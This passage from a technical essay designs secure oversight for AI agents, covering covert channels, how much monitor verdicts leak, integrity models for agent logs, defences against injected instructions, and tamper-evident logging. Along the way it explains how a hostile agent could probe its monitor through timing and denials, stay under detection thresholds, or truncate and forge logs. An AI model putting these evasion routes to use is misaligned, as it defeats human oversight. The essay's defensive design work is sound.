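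**Delays.** *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a processor that alternates between jobs from a low and a high security level. If each job takes time $\delta$, a low-level job finishes after $\delta$ when the high level is idle and after $2\delta$ when the high level also has a job. An agent that shares a processor with its monitor could tell in the same way when the monitor is running. Jobs from unrelated high-level programs can also cause long delays, so a long delay no longer proves that the monitor ran, but a short one still proves that it didn't. The paper also describes a network that applies the Bell–LaPadula rules to every message and still leaks information through the timing of its traffic.

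Designers can search for such paths systematically using a matrix, proposed by Kemmerer, of the resources that different parties share. They can check the resources one by one and revise the matrix as the design changes. This gives them more assurance that they have found every channel, but Kemmerer acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee they have.

### The NRL Pump

A designer could remove all these signals by sending no reply, but then entries can disappear without anyone noticing. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, call this design "blind write-up". The low side gets no sign of whether a message arrived, so it can't know to resend one that was lost. They also consider "read-down", in which the low side leaves messages in its own area and the high side collects them. The low side still gets no signal when the high side has read a message, so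 it may delete one too early. If the high side collects only once every $\tau$ seconds and the area holds one message, the low side can't safely send more than one message per $\tau$ seconds.

Ordinary acknowledgements solve the reliability problem but create a timing channel. Suppose a malicious program on the high side can make each acknowledgement arrive after either $\delta$ or $2\delta$, and a partner on the low side interprets these as 0 and 1. The number $N(k)$ of different messages that fit into a total time $k$ satisfies

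$$N(k) = N(k-\delta) + N(k-2\delta),$$

because every message ends in either a short or a long signal. This is the Fibonacci recurrence with a different time scale, so the number of messages grows by a factor of $(1+\sqrt5)/2$ in each interval $\delta$. The channel therefore carries

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\log_2\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx \frac{0.69}{\delta}$$

bits per unit of time. With more possible delays ($3\delta$, $4\delta$ and so on) the limit rises to $1/\delta$. If $\delta$ is 10 milliseconds, that is between 69 and 100 bits per second, from replies that contain nothing except "received".

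Kang and Moskowitz worked at the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, and their compromise became known as the NRL Pump. It is a trusted device that sits between the two sides. If the agent is on the low side and the monitor on the high side, it works like this:

1. The agent sends an entry to the Pump.
2. The Pump puts the entry into a buffer that has room for $n$ entries. If the buffer is full, the entry has to wait for a free place.
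3. After a random delay, the Pump acknowledges the entry, and the agent can discard its copy.
4. The Pump separately passes entries on to the monitor's side. It deletes each one when that side acknowledges it, and records how long the acknowledgement took.

The length of the random delay is the clever part. The Pump keeps a moving average $\bar H_m$ of how long the monitor's side took over the last $m$ entries, and it sets the average random delay $\bar A$ so that the agent's total wait is about the same:

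$$\bar A = \bar H_m - O - q\,\bar s.$$

$O$ is the fixed communication time, $q$ is the probability that the buffer is full, and $\bar s$ is the average wait for a free place when it is. If the monitor's side averages 50 milliseconds, the fixed time is 10 milliseconds, and the buffer is full a tenth of the time with an average wait of 20 milliseconds, the average random delay is $50 - 10 - 2 = 38$ milliseconds.

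Kang and Moskowitz draw the delays from an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. With a uniform distribution, the random delay would have a known limit, and any acknowledgement arriving after that limit would be a clear signal from the high side.

Matching the averages keeps the buffer from filling up, since a full buffer would let the high side control individual reply times. When nobody is cheating, the Pump reduces performance by almost nothing, because the agent waits little longer on average than the monitor's speed requires. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that the worst-case leak falls from $1/O$ to $1/(nO)$, provided that the averaging window is at least as long as the buffer. With a fixed time of 10 milliseconds and room for 100 entries, the leak falls from 100 bits per second to 1.

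That estimate is partly a judgment. Kang and Moskowitz considered three strategies that cooperating programs might use. In the hardest one to analyze, the high side signals by shifting the average itself, and for that case they wrote only that they felt the bound still held. In 2010 Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, in *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, were the first to model the Pump in certain situations as a communication system with feedback.

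The Pump doesn't satisfy noninterference because its designers, Kang and Moskowitz, accepted some leakage to keep it usable. The agent's average wait follows the monitor's average speed, so an agent that watches for long enough can still tell a busy hour from a quiet one. The worst case assumes a collaborator on the high side who deliberately sends signals to the agent. An honest monitor doesn't do this, so the agent will usually learn much less from it. The worst case becomes relevant if an attacker has taken over the monitor, or if the monitor is a model that might cooperate with the agent.

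In exchange for this small leak, the agent gets a reliable acknowledgement that the Pump has the entry, though not that the monitor has read it. If the buffer is in storage that survives a power failure and every entry has a number, a crash doesn't lose or duplicate anything. If an acknowledgement goes missing, the agent sends the entry again, and the Pump recognizes the number and acknowledges it without storing it again.

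Failures are harder to hide than delays. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes a network version of the Pump. When its connection to the high side fails, it immediately sends all outstanding acknowledgements to the low side, followed by a message that the connection is closing. An honest agent needs that message to avoid producing entries that nobody will receive, but a hostile agent would learn from it that the monitor may be offline. Kang and colleagues had studied the Pump's algorithms in normal operation but not yet during connection setup, error handling or recovery, so the $1/(nO)$ estimate doesn't cover those moments.

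A low-side program might also use connection requests to find out which high-side programs exist. The Pump therefore ignores requests from programs that an administrator hasn't registered, but it sends a rejection to a registered program that asks for a forbidden connection.

Kang and colleagues warn that only applications that need very little information back can use the Pump. It would therefore suit an agent's log of notes, but not a tool call whose result the agent needs for its next step.

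### Counting the bits

More generally, a reply with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and it carries that much only if all the values are equally likely. A log service with three reply codes, say "stored", "full" and "malformed", can reveal at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per call.

In practice, a reply reveals much less. If 98% of replies are "stored" and each of the other two comes back 1% of the time, a reply carries about 0.16 bits on average. The "malformed" reply depends only on the agent's own entry. An agent that sends a correct entry can get only two different replies, so the reply it gets reveals at most 1 bit about the hidden part of the system.

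Delays also count toward the limit. If the agent can distinguish eight different reply times, three codes become 24 combinations of code and time, and the limit rises to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.58$ bits. Timing accounts for 3 of those bits, so a designer who only reduces the number of codes may leave the larger part of the leak in place.

A visible verdict of "allowed" or "blocked" carries at most 1 bit. If the monitor blocks a share $p$ of the calls, and each call is independent of the others, the average is

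$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives about 0.08 bits per call, or 81 bits over 1,000 calls. Each "allowed" carries only about 0.014 bits, because the agent expected it, while each "blocked" carries 6.6 bits, so about 66 of the 81 bits come from the ten calls that the monitor blocked.

These figures are upper limits on what the agent learns about the monitor, since an agent that could already predict a verdict learns nothing from it. But the 0.08 figure assumes an ordinary mix of calls, and an agent that picks its calls to learn about the monitor can learn closer to 1 bit per call.

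A limit on denials reduces how much such an agent can learn from verdicts. The harness around Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after 20 denials in total. Without a limit, 1,000 calls could produce $2^{1000}$ sequences of verdicts, from which the agent could learn up to 1,000 bits. With at most 20 denials, there are about $2^{138}$ sequences, so the agent can learn at most about 138 bits. The separate limit of three denials in a row reduces this slightly.

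This count leaves out the reasons that come with a denial. A reason picked from a list of eight reveals at most 3 more bits. If the monitor writes the reason freely, there is no useful limit, because even one sentence can describe exactly what the monitor looks for. Whether the monitor explains denials in free text therefore probably matters much more than whether the agent sees the verdict.

Small leaks also matter more here than they did for the military. Under a common 1980s standard for secure systems, covert channels slower than 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, which is reasonable if the secret is a long document. The secrets useful to an agent are much smaller. Whether a person is watching the current session is a single bit, and which 5 out of 100 sessions a person will check is about 26 bits.

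### What an honest agent loses

A designer can reduce what verdicts reveal by combining them, by delaying them, or by replacing them with a fixed reply. With 1% of calls blocked independently, the numbers look like this:

| Reply | Most bits per call | Average bits per call | What an honest agent lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict after every call | 1 | 0.081 | Nothing, apart from the reason |
| One verdict per 10 calls | 0.1 | 0.045 | Which call was wrong |
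| One verdict per 100 calls | 0.01 | 0.009 | Which call was wrong, and any early warning |
| All verdicts at the end of the session | 1 | 0.081 | The chance to correct itself during the session |
| Always the same reply | 0 | 0 | Any sign that something went wrong |

**Batching.** A combined verdict reports only whether the monitor flagged at least one call in the group. With groups of ten, the worst-case amount of information revealed falls by a factor of ten, but the average falls by less than half, because almost 10% of groups are flagged and each verdict is therefore less predictable than a verdict on a single call. An honest agent whose group is flagged has ten calls to recheck, since batching is meant to withhold the further $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits it would need to find out which one was wrong.

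Delaying the monitor's verdicts changes when the agent gets information, but not how much it gets. A hostile agent can't use delayed verdicts to adapt its behavior within the session, and if it keeps no memory between sessions, it may never be able to use them. The verdicts have to come out at a scheduled time, because a verdict that appears as soon as the monitor finishes also reveals how long the monitor took. An honest agent may lose a lot of work to the delay. If it makes a mistake in step 5 of a 50-step job and hears about it at the end, it may have to redo the 45 steps that built on the mistake.

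**Fixed replies.** A service that always answers "received" after the same interval passes the noninterference test, even when the model includes a clock. Whether this is a good idea depends on the service. It works well for a log if the service first puts the entry into space reserved for that agent, so that "received" is true. The service can also return detailed errors about the agent's own entries, because those reveal nothing about the monitor, so an honest agent loses almost nothing.

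A fixed reply works badly for a monitor that blocks actions. If the harness returns "done" after blocking a file edit, the agent will see that the file hasn't changed the next time it reads the file. Until then, an honest agent works from a false assumption and might tell its user that it fixed a bug when it didn't.

Batching or delaying verdicts causes a similar problem with such a monitor. If the harness holds actions back until the verdict arrives, the agent can't continue when its next step depends on the result, as it usually does. If the harness lets the actions go ahead, the monitor can only flag them afterwards. A more practical compromise for a monitor that blocks is probably to return each verdict immediately, with a reason from a short fixed list, and to limit the number of denials. An honest agent then usually learns enough to choose another approach, and the designer can calculate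 the most that a hostile agent could learn.

These calculations cover only what reaches the agent while it runs. If developers use a monitor's verdicts as a reward in training, they push the model toward whatever the monitor approves. The trained model can then carry information about the monitor's judgments even though it never had permission to read them.

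## Read-only access for agents and for monitors

In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba set out rules for integrity, which Bell–LaPadula leaves unprotected. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, so everyone should be able to read it, but military logistics depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single security level can't express both requirements. An agent's written rules likewise need to be readable by everyone and changeable by hardly anyone.

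### The Biba model

Biba gives every subject and object an integrity level. An object's level reflects how much harm its sabotage could do, and a subject's level reflects how far people trust it not to do such harm. Write $I(x)$ for the level of $x$. The version that Biba recommended, called strict integrity, has two main rules:

$$s \text{ can observe } o \;\Rightarrow\; I(o) \ge I(s),$$

$$s \text{ can alter } o \;\Rightarrow\; I(s) \ge I(o).$$

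People shorten these to "no read down, no write up". The second rule stops direct sabotage. The first stops a trusted program from picking up bad data and spreading it. Suppose subject $s_1$ reads object $o_1$ and writes to $o_2$, then $s_2$ reads $o_2$ and writes to $o_3$, and so on. Every step satisfies

$$I(o_{i+1}) \le I(s_i) \le I(o_i),$$

so information never reaches an object more trusted than the one it came from. A third rule bars a subject from calling a more trusted subject into action.

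Biba also described looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted object it has read. Under the ring policy, a subject may read anything and keeps its level, but its programmers must check what it reads. Biba preferred strict integrity because it gave the most practicable protection and was fairly easy to understand. The low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program could lock itself out of files it needed to change, and only a restart would restore its level.

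Designers of AI agents face the same problem. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the low-water mark to a model, which loses the right to authorize high-integrity actions once it reads untrusted data. A similar system, FIDES, combines the secrecy and integrity labels of everything in the planning model's context and checks each tool call against the result, according to *SPA* (2026). But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that the context's label can quickly become too restrictive. Clearing the context serves the same purpose for an agent as Biba's restart.

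### Two labels for every object

Ray (2018), in *Mandatory Access Control for Integrity*, gives the combined rules. Let $\lambda$ be the secrecy level and $\omega$ the integrity level. Then

$$S \text{ can read } O \text{ only if } \lambda(S) \ge \lambda(O) \text{ and } \omega(S) \le \omega(O),$$

$$S \text{ can write } O \text{ only if } \lambda(S) \le \lambda(O) \text{ and } \omega(S) \ge \omega(O).$$

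The labels have to be independent. If one label served for both, each rule would require the subject and object to have equal levels, so no information could pass between levels.

Suppose the coding agent from the running example has low secrecy and low integrity. The five objects then come out like this:

| Object | Secrecy | Integrity | Agent may read | Agent may write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Low | Low | Yes | Yes |
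| Written rules | Low | High | Yes | No |
| Action log | High | High | No | No |
| Monitor's verdicts | High | High | No | No |
| Audit schedule | High | High | No | No |

Four of the rows are what a designer would want. The agent can read its rules because they aren't secret, and it can't change them because $\omega(\text{agent}) \ge \omega(\text{rules})$ is false.

Bell–LaPadula allows the agent to write to an action log at a higher confidentiality level, but Biba forbids this because the log is more trusted than the agent. Restricting the agent to appending entries doesn't resolve the conflict, since Biba treats appending as a form of writing. The designer could give the log a low integrity label instead, but the agent would then have write-only access and could overwrite the evidence.

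Biba also requires a directory to be at least as trusted as everything in it, because someone who changes a name along a file's path can make that path lead to a different file. A coding agent's rules and version history are often stored in the workspace, which the agent may edit freely. This breaks the requirement, so the sandbox has to protect the names and locations of these files as well as their contents.

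### A trusted intermediary

Biba's design for message queues partly resolves the conflict over the log. Each message has its own integrity level, and a process can add only messages whose level is no higher than its own. A log could likewise hold an agent's notes as low-integrity entries alongside high-integrity ones. This still requires a program that adds an entry without letting the sender alter the others.

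David Clark and David Wilson built a model around such programs in 1987, when they compared commercial security with military security. A bank clerk can't edit account balances directly but can run a transfer program that debits one account and credits another by the same amount. In their model, people reach important data only through certified programs of this kind, called transformation procedures.

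For an agent's log, the recorder is the transformation procedure. The log is a "constrained data item", which only transformation procedures may change. The agent's note is an "unconstrained data item", meaning untrusted input. Whatever the note contains, the recorder must either turn it into a valid entry or reject it. A separate verification procedure checks that the log is still in a valid state.

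The system also keeps a list of permitted triples, each made up of a user, a procedure and the data that procedure may access. The agent gets one triple, (agent, add entry, log), and none for deleting entries. Only the person who certifies a procedure may change its triples, and that person may not run the procedure.

So the agent never writes to the log itself. It sends a note to the recorder, which adds the time, a number and the sender's identity, and writes the entry. This violates strict integrity because the recorder reads an untrusted note and writes to a trusted log, and because the agent calls a more trusted program. The recorder therefore needs an exemption, much like a trusted subject under Bell–LaPadula, but the program can be small enough for people to check thoroughly. Biba's treatment of the operating-system kernel suggests that the recorder should copy each note into its own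 memory before checking it, so that the agent can't change the note between the check and the write.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and their conversations, has an operation called "endorse" for such exemptions. It is designed to weaken the integrity guarantee while keeping the secrecy guarantee, so the recorder can accept an agent's notes without letting the agent see any of the log. The recorder can properly endorse only that this agent sent this text at this time, not that the text is true.

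### What an agent gains from reading its rules

An agent must see a rule to follow it deliberately, but seeing the rule doesn't guarantee compliance. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge proposed actions. The models permitted the operation in 349 of the 447 usable answers about dangerous operations (78%). That figure probably overstates the failure, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, reasoning that an agent working alone might approve its own request. The result is still a good reason to enforce the rules outside the model.

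Written rules also help only if they match what the system enforces. Jing's architecture has a policy gate, which approves or refuses actions, and a sandbox, which limits where approved actions can write. The two used different lists of writable folders, so the sandbox could refuse work that the gate had approved. The full system wrongly refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks, and Jing traces these refusals to that mismatch. An agent that had read the gate's rules would still have planned work that the sandbox blocked.

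Rules can reveal how the monitoring works. "Don't send customer data outside the company" is an instruction an honest agent can follow. "The monitor flags any attachment over 10 megabytes" mostly describes how the overseers check, and it gives a hostile agent a threshold to stay under. The designer can put instructions and monitoring details in separate files and give the monitoring file a high secrecy label, but even a plain list of forbidden actions still reveals some of what the overseers worry about.

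### What an agent gains from reading its own record

If a session crashes after the agent has sent 12 of 20 emails, the record shows where to resume, so nobody gets the same message twice. In a long job, the record preserves early steps that no longer fit in the model's context. It can also carry information between sessions, such as a setting that the test suite needs.

OpenClaw-type agents already keep such memory in text files, and often separate long-term lessons from daily notes. Pirch and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses its history into memory, it may preserve mistakes or text that an attacker planted. A record that contains a web page is therefore no more trustworthy than the page, and should keep its integrity label when the agent reads it again.

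An agent that can read a record of its own calls and their results learns little new, except which kinds of action produce an entry. It learns far more if the same file contains the monitor's comments. How much it learns also depends on whether the designer gives it full, redacted or delayed access.

**Full access** is simplest to build and best for debugging. It should cover at most the agent's own sessions for the same user. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, one user could get data from another user's session.

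Redacted access leaves out what the monitor wrote. A copy with those entries deleted still fails the noninterference test if "removed" markers or gaps in the numbering remain. The easiest way to pass is for the recorder to write a second file, with its own numbering, that contains only the agent's calls and the results it received. That file is nearly as useful as the full log for recovering from a crash.

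With delayed access, the agent sees a record only after a fixed time. This works for learning from finished jobs but not for resuming a crashed one. The delay hides information that soon goes out of date, such as whether a person is watching the current session. It does much less to hide how the monitor generally behaves, since last month's verdicts may still be a good guide to what it will flag today.

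For a coding agent, the second file is probably the best default. The agent can have it immediately, and can even edit it, because the monitor relies on the original.

### Why the monitor should only read

The monitor needs to read the agent's workspace, rules and log, but it should not be able to change them. If it could repair the agent's code, nobody independent would have reviewed the repair, and a later investigator might not be able to tell whose change caused a fault. Read-only access also limits the damage a monitor can do if a malicious file misleads it. The monitor only has to write its verdicts, and append-only access is enough for that.

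Bell–LaPadula already keeps the monitor from writing to the workspace. Under strict integrity, a high-integrity monitor cannot read anything a low-integrity agent has produced, so it cannot do its job. Under the low-water mark policy, it can read the agent's work, but doing so lowers its own integrity level, and it can then no longer write a trusted verdict.

That leaves the ring policy, which lets the monitor read the work and still issue the verdict. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the policy assumes that the subject can process its inputs correctly, whatever they contain. This is plausible for a short program that compares a payment with a list of approved accounts, but much less so for a language model, because current models can't reliably separate data from instructions, as Pirch and colleagues point out.

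### Untrusted text in an intact log

A log entry that nobody has altered can still be false or dangerous for a monitor to read. An agent's log is full of web pages, emails, source code and the agent's own explanations. Any of these can contain text meant to influence the monitor, such as a false statement that a manager has already approved an action.

The first defence is to divide each entry into fixed fields according to who supplied the content:

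| Field | Who supplies it | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Number, time, agent's identity | Recorder | These are correct, if the recorder works |
| Tool and arguments | Agent, copied by the recorder | The agent requested exactly this call |
| Tool's result | Tool, copied by the recorder | This text came back; it may be false or contain instructions |
| Reason for the call | Agent | The agent gave this reason |

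The recorder also has to encode free text so that a line break inside it can't look like the start of a new entry. Jing's system goes further and lets an agent submit an action as a typed record, with an operation from a closed list, full file paths and typed arguments. A checker can judge such a record without interpreting a shell command. But coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, and Jing's system keeps a second channel for those.

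Something still has to read the free text, and the safest reader is one that cannot act. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed for agents in general. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data, while another model has tools but never sees that data.

The quarantined model would read the log entries and fill in a short form. For example, it could choose one of six categories and one of four severity levels, then answer yes or no to "a person should look at this". Ordinary code would check that the form is valid and pass it on. This form has $6 \times 4 \times 2 = 48$ possible values, or at most 5.6 bits, so it can't carry an instruction hidden in a web page.

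The pattern keeps hidden text from using the monitor's powers, but the text can still cause the quarantined model to fill in the form wrongly and rate a dangerous action as harmless. A sensible precaution is to check the tool names and arguments against fixed rules first, and to let the model's answer raise an alarm but never cancel one.

*Language-Based Agent Control* lets a subordinate model call tools freely until it reads untrusted data, after which information-flow rules restrict its calls. Under the same rules, a monitor that needs tools could look up the company's policy and the agent's assignment before opening the log, which is untrusted.

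### Who else may read the log

People need access too, and some have reasons to misuse it. AU-9, the NIST control that protects audit information, also requires the system to alert named people when it detects unauthorized access or changes, according to STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*.

Two optional additions to AU-9 deal with insiders. The first limits who may manage the logging, because privileged users who are subject to an audit may inhibit it or modify its records, according to CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*. The second gives chosen privileged users read-only access, which keeps them from deleting records to cover up malicious activity, according to myctrl.tools' *AU-9(6) Read-Only Access*.

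An AI agent with administrator rights is the kind of user that the first addition describes. The developer who started the agent is too, because the log contains the developer's instructions as well as the agent's actions. The developer may have good reasons to read the log, but shouldn't be able to switch it off or edit it.

NIST plans versions of its controls for single agents and for groups of agents. On October 20, 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered an annotated outline only for predictive AI, so organizations have to adapt the general controls themselves. For the coding agent, the result could look like this, with R for read, A for append, C for change, D for delete and a dash for no access:

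| | Workspace | Written rules | Action log | Monitor's verdicts | Audit schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | R A C D | R | – | – | – |
| Recorder | – | – | A | – | – |
| Monitor | R | R | R | A | – |
| Human reviewer | R | R | R | R | R |
| Rules administrator | – | R A C D | – | – | – |

The agent's dash under "action log" doesn't prevent it from sending notes to the recorder or reading the second file. The harness also has to read each verdict to carry it out. A person or program not listed in the table draws up the audit schedule.

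### Erasing personal data without changing the log

AU-9 counts personal data as part of the audit information, and an agent's log can contain a lot of it. A bug report may include a customer's name, address and order history, and the recorder copies all of it when the agent opens the report. If the customer later asks the company to erase the data, the request conflicts with the rule that nobody should be able to delete log entries.

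The usual way out is to destroy a key instead of an entry:

1. The recorder creates a random encryption key for each customer and puts it in a separate key store, which allows deletion.
2. It encrypts the customer's data with that key and writes only the encrypted version to the log.
3. A reviewer who has permission to see the data asks the key store to decrypt it.
4. When the company has to erase the data, it destroys the key and every copy of it.

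The encrypted text stays in the log, but nobody can read it any more. If a hash chain (a series of checksums in which each depends on the one before) protects the log, the chain still verifies because it was computed from the encrypted text, which hasn't changed.

The key store's backups must also allow deletion, or the key will survive in them. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted, including any in a monitor's context or a reviewer's notes. Unencrypted fields such as file names may still identify the customer.

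The hardest part is finding the personal data in free text. The recorder could avoid the search by encrypting all of a session's text with one key, but if the session involved 30 customers, deleting the key to erase one customer's data would make the text about all 30 unreadable.

Anyone who can destroy keys can destroy evidence, even though the log is append-only, so the agent shouldn't have any access to the key store. A company can also require two people to approve each deletion, and have the recorder log who approved it and why.

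## Append-only logs and proof that they were not altered

In the coding-agent example, the recorder is only permitted to append to the action log. An agent that gains administrator rights may be able to switch off whatever enforces that limit. The log's owner can respond either by keeping the log on storage that blocks alterations or by building it so that any alteration can be detected.

### Storage that refuses changes

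Linux can mark a file as append-only with the command `chattr +a`. Programs can then add to the end of the file but can't overwrite, shorten, rename or delete it, even if they run under the account that owns it. Removing the mark takes a specific privilege, CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE, which the administrator account (root) normally has. The mark therefore restricts an agent that runs as an ordinary user, but an agent that runs as root can normally remove it. Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers, withholds this privilege by default, so an agent can be root inside its container and still be unable to remove the mark.

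Write-once media don't depend on privileges, because no command can make a recorded disc blank again. Paper works too. In the 1980s the astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't erase the record.

Cloud providers offer a software version called an object lock. Amazon S3's has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked object. In compliance mode, nobody in the account, including the root user, can delete it until the retention date passes. Each object is a whole file, and the recorder can't add lines to a locked one, so it has to collect entries and upload them in batches. If it uploads once a minute, up to a minute of entries is still on the agent's machine.

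| Storage | Whom it stops | Who can still get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux append-only mark | Ordinary accounts, including the file's owner | Root, or anyone who can write to the disk directly |
| Write-once disc or paper | Anyone working over the network | Someone in the room, who can destroy it or swap it for another |
| Object lock, governance mode | Most users of the cloud account | Users with the bypass permission |
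| Object lock, compliance mode | Every user of the account | The provider, or whoever can close the account |

These protections don't help an auditor who receives a copy of the log, because the copy looks the same whether or not the original was locked. Cryptography can make the copy checkable, within limits that Schneier and Kelsey set out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). It can reveal deletion but not prevent it. It can't protect entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine, because the attacker can then make the machine write anything. It isn't needed if the recorder has a fast, reliable and secure connection to a trusted machine, because the recorder can send each entry there.

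Most agents run on machines with a network connection, so immediately sending each log entry to another machine is probably the best simple design. The cryptography is useful when the connection fails, when the agent might interfere with it, or when someone doesn't trust the owner of the receiving machine.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, such as 256 bits, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or work back from a hash to an unpredictable input.

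In a hash chain, each value depends on the new entry and on the value before it:

$$C_i = H(C_{i-1} \,\|\, X_i).$$

Here $X_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000 entries, every value from $C_{500}$ to $C_{1000}$ changes. An auditor who saved the old $C_{1000}$ somewhere safe can recompute the chain and see that the final value no longer matches.

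Without a saved value, the chain is very little proof that the log was not altered. The formula contains no secret, so whoever holds the log can change entry 500 and recompute the 501 values from $C_{500}$ to $C_{1000}$ to produce a valid chain. An ordinary laptop can do this in well under a second.

Fixing this requires something the log's holder doesn't have, such as a secret key that is no longer on the machine or a copy of an old chain value held by someone else.

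### Keys that the recorder erases

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Nobody can produce a valid tag for a new message without the key. But a recorder that used one fixed key for all its entries would have to keep the key on its machine, where an attacker who took over the machine would find it.

Schneier and Kelsey's solution is to replace the key after every entry. Before the log begins, the recorder and a trusted machine agree on a starting secret $A_0$. Entry $j$ has data $D_j$ and a type $W_j$, such as "tool call" or "customer data". The recorder then does the following:

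1. It derives an encryption key, $K_j = H(\text{“Encryption Key”}, W_j, A_j)$.
2. It encrypts the data to get $E_{K_j}(D_j)$.
3. It extends a hash chain, $Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, E_{K_j}(D_j), W_j)$.
4. It computes a tag on the chain value, $Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j)$.
5. It writes the type, the encrypted data, $Y_j$ and $Z_j$ to the log.
6. It computes the next secret, $A_{j+1} = H(\text{“Increment Hash”}, A_j)$, and erases $A_j$ and $K_j$.

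Suppose an agent takes over the recorder's machine just after the recorder finishes entry 500. The agent finds 500 encrypted entries and the secret $A_{501}$.

Suppose the agent tries to change entry 350, which shows that it opened a file of passwords. The change alters $Y_{350}$ and every chain value after it, so the agent needs new tags for entries 350 to 500. Those tags require $A_{350}$ to $A_{500}$, which the agent can recover from $A_{501}$ only by reversing the hash function. Reading entry 350 is just as hard, because its encryption key came from $A_{350}$. The trusted machine knows $A_0$, so it can apply the hash 350 times to get $A_{350}$, then decrypt the entry and check its tag.

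The agent can compute $A_{502}$, $A_{503}$ and so on, so entries from 501 onward are worthless as evidence. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey gave the general caveat that such logs work only if the machine does not falsify entries when it writes them.

If the agent takes over before the recorder has carried out step 6 for entry 500, it finds $A_{500}$ and can rewrite that entry. Erasing a key also protects the log only if no copy survives. For example, a virtual machine snapshot made at entry 100 contains $A_{100}$, and anyone who obtains the snapshot can compute every later key.

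The scheme gives the recorder a kind of write-only access to its own log. After step 6 it can't read what it has just written, and no administrator can restore that ability by changing a permission. The trusted machine can also grant partial read access, for example by giving a monitor the keys for tool calls but not those for customer data. If the monitor asks for a customer-data entry but labels it a tool call, the wrong $W_j$ produces a useless key. A correct $K_j$ decrypts one entry but can't be used to forge any, because nobody can derive $A_j$ from $K_j$.

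The trusted machine can forge the log because it knows $A_0$, so the scheme can't convince an outsider who distrusts that machine. Jason Holt later adapted the idea to digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can make but anyone can check with the matching public key.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the underlying property in 1997 and named it forward integrity. It means that someone who takes over a logging machine can't alter the entries made before the takeover without being detected. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with the first definition. Bellare and Yee (2001) worked out the theory of message authentication codes (MACs) whose keys change over time and applied them to access logs. Ordinary logging software now offers the technique. According to the syslog-ng manual page *secure logging*, one of the program's modules encrypts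 each entry with its own key, derives the next key from it and immediately discards the old one.

### Deleting the newest entries

An attacker who has just broken in usually cares most about the last few entries, since they record the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey's method for forward integrity protects these entries poorly. If the agent deletes entries 481 to 500, the tags on entries 1 to 480 are still valid, and the log looks as if nothing happened after entry 480. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. The trusted machine can detect it only if it has a record of how many entries there should be.

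In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, the recorder registers each new log with the trusted machine, so nobody can later pretend that the log never existed. When the recorder closes a log, it writes a final entry and erases the last key, so nobody can fake an earlier ending afterwards. An agent's log stays open for as long as the agent works, and during that time there is no final entry to check for.

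One remedy is for the recorder to report its latest entry number and tag to the trusted machine at short intervals. The attacker can then remove only what came after the last report. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer can adjust this interval depending on how often takeovers seem likely.

Another defense is to write an entry at fixed times even when nothing happens. The agent in the example can't recreate entries 481, 482 and so on, because their keys are gone, so the log stops there and the trusted machine notices at the next check. Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate wastes computing power and storage, but they had devices such as medical implants in mind. On a normal computer, an extra entry every ten seconds adds 8,640 small entries a day, which takes little computing power or storage.

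Several recorders can also protect one another's logs. In what Schneier and Kelsey call a hash lattice, one machine sends its current chain value to another, which writes it into its own log and sends its own value back. A company with 20 agents on separate machines could do this with little overhead. To hide the deletion of entries made before the last exchange, an attacker would have to take over the other machines as well.

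In Ma and Tsudik's own remedy, the recorder combines each new tag with a single running tag for the whole log and erases the individual tags. After the takeover at entry 500, the agent finds only the running tag that covers all 500 entries. To pass off the first 480 entries as the complete log, it would need the running tag as it stood at entry 480, but it can't remove the last 20 tags from the current one without the erased keys.

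Combining the tags into one also saves space. With 256-bit values, the chain value and tag in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme add 512 bits to every entry. However, a failed check on the combined tag shows only that something in the log is wrong, which could be one entry or all of them. Keeping the individual tags would reveal where the damage is, but can make truncation possible again if they are readable.

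Ma and Tsudik also found that when an outside verifier checks a log in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a valid tag on the last entry doesn't guarantee that the earlier entries are genuine, so the trusted machine has to check every tag.

### Merkle trees

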